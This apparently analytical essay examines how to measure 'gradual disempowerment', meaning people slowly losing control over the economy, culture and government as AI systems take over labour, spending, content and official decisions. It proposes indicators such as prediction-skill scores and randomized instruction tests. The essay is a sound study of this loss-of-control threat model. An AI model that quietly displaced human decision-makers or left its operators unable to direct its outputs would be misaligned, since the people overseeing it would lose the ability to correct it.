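The first productivity figures for the third quarter came out on 5 November, about five weeks after the quarter ended, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A month later the bureau raised its estimate of productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%. Revisions can also reverse each other. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the bureau had cut productivity growth for the first quarter from 0.8% to 0.3%, and by September the official figure was 0.8% again. For the second quarter, estimated growth in unit labour costs went from 1.3% to 1.2%, then 1.9%, then 0.9% within about four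 months.

These are annual growth rates, so their effect on the level of labour's share is smaller, but not negligible. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, gave the first estimate for early 2026 as 54.1%. By August the figure was 53.7%, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The estimate for the second quarter moved much less, from 52.9% in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) to 52.8%. If AI were lowering the share by 0.1 points a quarter, the decline over a year would be 0.4 points, the same size as the revision to the early 2026 figure.

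### What has moved it before

The American labour share reached 66.2% in late 1960. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve put the normal post-war range at 60% to 65% and dated the decline from 2001, in a speech summarised in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, 2026) describes a sharp fall from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, about ten stable years after the Great Recession, and another fall since the pandemic. Analysts therefore date the start of the decline slightly differently, even with an official quarterly series.

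Most of this happened before generative AI was in wide use. Kulveit and colleagues, citing a different data set, describe the share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. The bureau's 52.7% is more than seven points lower, but some of that gap comes from the difference in definitions. The definition matters as much in the other official measure, which covers the whole economy and counts only employees' pay. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, by this measure, 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half of gross domestic income. Crossing 50% has no particular effect on workers' bargaining power.

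Garga and Olivei tested two explanations for the fall in labour's share of income since the pandemic. Firms may have gained market power, which lets them raise prices without raising pay, or better technology may have let them produce the same output with less labour. The decline appears in many industries and under several definitions, so neither a shift towards industries with few workers nor a quirk of one measure can easily explain all of it. Garga and Olivei found some role for technology and more limited evidence for a separate rise in market power, although new technology may itself have given some firms more market power.

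"Technology" is much broader than AI, however. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains mostly came from a decade of ordinary automation, tighter control of costs and capital spending. Daco expects the share could keep falling, but the only effect he attributes to AI so far is concentrating the gains in fewer firms. Phillips quotes a JPMorgan economist who found that the return on capital had also risen since the pandemic, which makes a measurement error less likely but doesn't identify the cause. There is good evidence that the decline is real, but only weak evidence, at least up to the autumn of 2026, that AI caused it.

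### Losing control without losing pay, and the reverse

The bureau's measure of labour's share covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of American output. It excludes government, so the published figure would not change if AI replaced every soldier, police officer and tax inspector in the country. Kulveit and colleagues consider those jobs among the most important because the people who hold them can refuse an order.

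Pay can also stay steady in businesses where people have lost control. A bank's loan officers may approve whatever the AI recommends and still earn the same salaries. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken them all. Wages rise at first because people move to the remaining tasks, which cheap AI makes more valuable. In such an economy, pay would look reassuring until quite late. Spending on training might fall much sooner, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace.

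Labour's share could also fall a long way while people kept control. They might own the AI companies through pension funds, or tax them and spend the money as voters chose. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last, because people living on state payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on their work. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not protect a group during rapid change, since England's landed aristocracy was rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocracy lost its power over generations, and a country that had shared out ownership would have time to act. A low labour share seems better evidence that one source of people's influence has weakened than that they have lost control.

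### Spending that AI decides

In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of output, so what people choose to buy largely determines what companies make. If AI systems made those choices, companies would have reason to cater to the systems. National accounts cannot track this shift because they record who paid, not who decided, and no other official figure tracks it.

Banks, card companies and suppliers of purchasing software could count payments that no person had approved, but they would first have to define approval. Suppose an AI assistant spends a household's monthly grocery budget of $500. The unapproved spending is zero if setting the budget counts as approval, but $500 if a person must approve each purchase. Even a click to approve each purchase would be weak evidence of human control if people clicked by reflex.

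A rise could also be harmless. The household may dislike shopping, and can cancel the arrangement at any time. Or companies may start applying the label "AI" to software they have used for years to restock shelves and bid for advertising space.

### Content that AI makes

Culture has depended on people to make things and pass them on, which limited how far it could drift from what they wanted. An increase in AI-made content might weaken that limit, but only if people consume it. In November 2025 the music service Deezer reported that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-made, but that these accounted for only around 0.5% of listening. Deezer thought that up to 70% of that listening was fraudulent. Counting uploads would therefore give a much higher estimate of AI's influence on music than counting listening.

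Deezer chooses when to release figures on uploads of AI-generated music, and no general series combines them with figures for books, video and news. A combined measure would need a rule for mixed work, such as an article that a journalist reported and an AI drafted. Deezer's figure could rise because detection software had improved, or because making a track had become so cheap that people uploaded thousands, hoping someone would play one.

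The share of content made by AI would also leave out AI's role in choosing what people see and hear. If human musicians make every song on a service but an algorithm picks what each listener hears, the AI-made share is 0%, even though musicians may be writing to suit the algorithm. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to encounter culture increasingly through AI intermediaries, so who selects content may matter more than who makes it.

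### Revenue that depends on human work

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded largely by income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens.

In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government raised about 49% of its revenue from individual income tax and 35% from payroll taxes, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Payroll taxes depend directly on work, but income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains. If a fifth of income tax came from investments, the share of revenue that depended on work would be 39 + 35 = 74%. The US Treasury publishes monthly totals within about two weeks, but the breakdown of income by type, which this calculation needs, takes around two years.

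The delay is a problem because the figure that is available sooner could move the wrong way. If an AI boom raised share prices and people paid more tax on their gains, revenue from "individuals" would rise while the part that depended on their work shrank. The share of revenue from work can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in payroll tax or higher tariffs that bring in more customs revenue.

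A low share is not conclusive either. Norway earns a great deal of money from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil money came in. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run it.

### Laws and official decisions

People write, interpret and enforce laws, and officials can use discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result. If AI took over much of this work, politicians might still vote on bills that none of them could draft or fully understand.

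The US government's annual inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI by federal agencies. It counts uses rather than decisions, so software that transcribes meetings counts as much as software that helps decide who gets a benefit. The total can also grow just because agencies are reporting more carefully. It would be more informative to sample decisions and record who proposed each one, who could change it, and whether anyone did.

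Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can understand it. Complexity is easy to calculate from published text, and a century of data could serve as a baseline. But tax law was hard to understand long before AI, and a parliament that combines several bills into one makes its laws longer without changing who wrote them. AI could also make the wording simpler while people lost control over the content.

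A measure restricted to AI would miss simpler automation. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, using little more than an average of their yearly income. People regained control because some of them could take the government to court. Another of Kulveit and colleagues' proposals, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes, comes closer to measuring that ability. One could record what share of court rulings against the government the responsible agencies carry out within six months. That share might fall because courts had started to order harder things, so one would have to compare similar rulings.

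### The adoption objection

Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many such proposals do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost nothing important, and many will think the AI is doing valuable work for them. The forum's index attributes the post to David Scott Krueger and dates it 8 December 2025. Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so this criticism comes from someone who takes the hypothesis seriously.

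The objection is right, as the delivery company example shows. But adoption figures are still worth having, because they show where AI is being used and therefore where a test of control would be most useful.

The same criticism applies to the public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence*, whose stated purpose is to gather metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society and recent news from government, business and society. Its introduction lists roles that AI may take over, including labour, creativity, companionship and decision-making. These are matters of use and influence rather than human control.

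The introduction to the dashboard gives no definitions, sources or timetable for its indicators. The page reloads the indicators and the news each time someone opens it, and a copy saved in May 2026 contains the headings but none of the figures. This is a serious weakness in a record of gradual change, because a historian in 2040 could not use the saved page to learn what the public might have known in 2026. Keeping every dated version, as economists do with revised statistics, would easily fix this.

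### Could the remedies work?

Krueger suggests adding interviews and other social research to the adoption figures. Interviews could distinguish a programmer who delegates dull work from one who no longer understands the product. General questions about feeling in control would be risky, because developers badly misjudged their own speed with AI. Questions about events are better, such as when someone last rejected the system's proposal, what happened next, and who could do the job if the system stopped. Interviewing the same people every year would also reduce the reliance on fading memories of how things used to be, provided the first round came early enough.

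A mathematical approach would use a formal definition of power. One definition, from research on AI agents, is roughly how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals if it acted optimally. Assuming optimal action is a problem when the agent is a person. Krueger imagines an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. If the remote has eight buttons, each with a different effect, a person acting optimally could produce any effect they wanted every time. Someone who doesn't know which button does what has a one in eight chance of getting the right one on the first press. The formal measure is the same for both people, so it doesn't show how much the owner can actually do with the device.

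One of the replies to Krueger makes a related point about music. A programming language can produce any sound, while a piano can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Counting the available options would therefore rank the programming language higher, even though most people who want to compose would be better off with the piano.

Krueger also proposes asking whether people can predict what a system will do. A bank could have its loan officers guess the AI's decision on 100 applications. If the AI approves 80% of them, an officer who always guesses "approve" will be right 80 times, so a fair score is

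skill = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

An officer who gets 90 right scores (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, halfway between blind guessing and perfect prediction. The bank could repeat the test monthly at little cost. A falling score might be an early sign that the officers no longer understand the system, or it might only mean that the AI has begun to use better information than they have.

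But prediction and control can each exist without the other. A prisoner may know the guards' routine and have no power to change it, while a patient who could never predict a surgeon's movements can refuse the operation. Krueger's example of an artist is more useful. Someone who can realise a particular vision is empowered, whereas prompting an image generator and keeping the best result is closer to curating.

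That suggests testing whether people can get a result they specified in advance. Suppose a bank has 40 branches that use the same lending system. Its directors pick 20 at random and tell the system to lend 10% more to farms there over the next quarter, without accepting more risk. If farm lending rises by 9% in those branches and by 1% in the others, the instruction produced eight of the ten percentage points the directors asked for. If the effect of similar instructions shrank year after year, the directors would be losing control in the sense that matters here, regardless of how much the bank used AI. A shortage of creditworthy farmers could also cause that decline, so the directors would need to vary what they asked for.

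The bank would have to give some instructions mainly as tests, and it would learn only about requests of that size.
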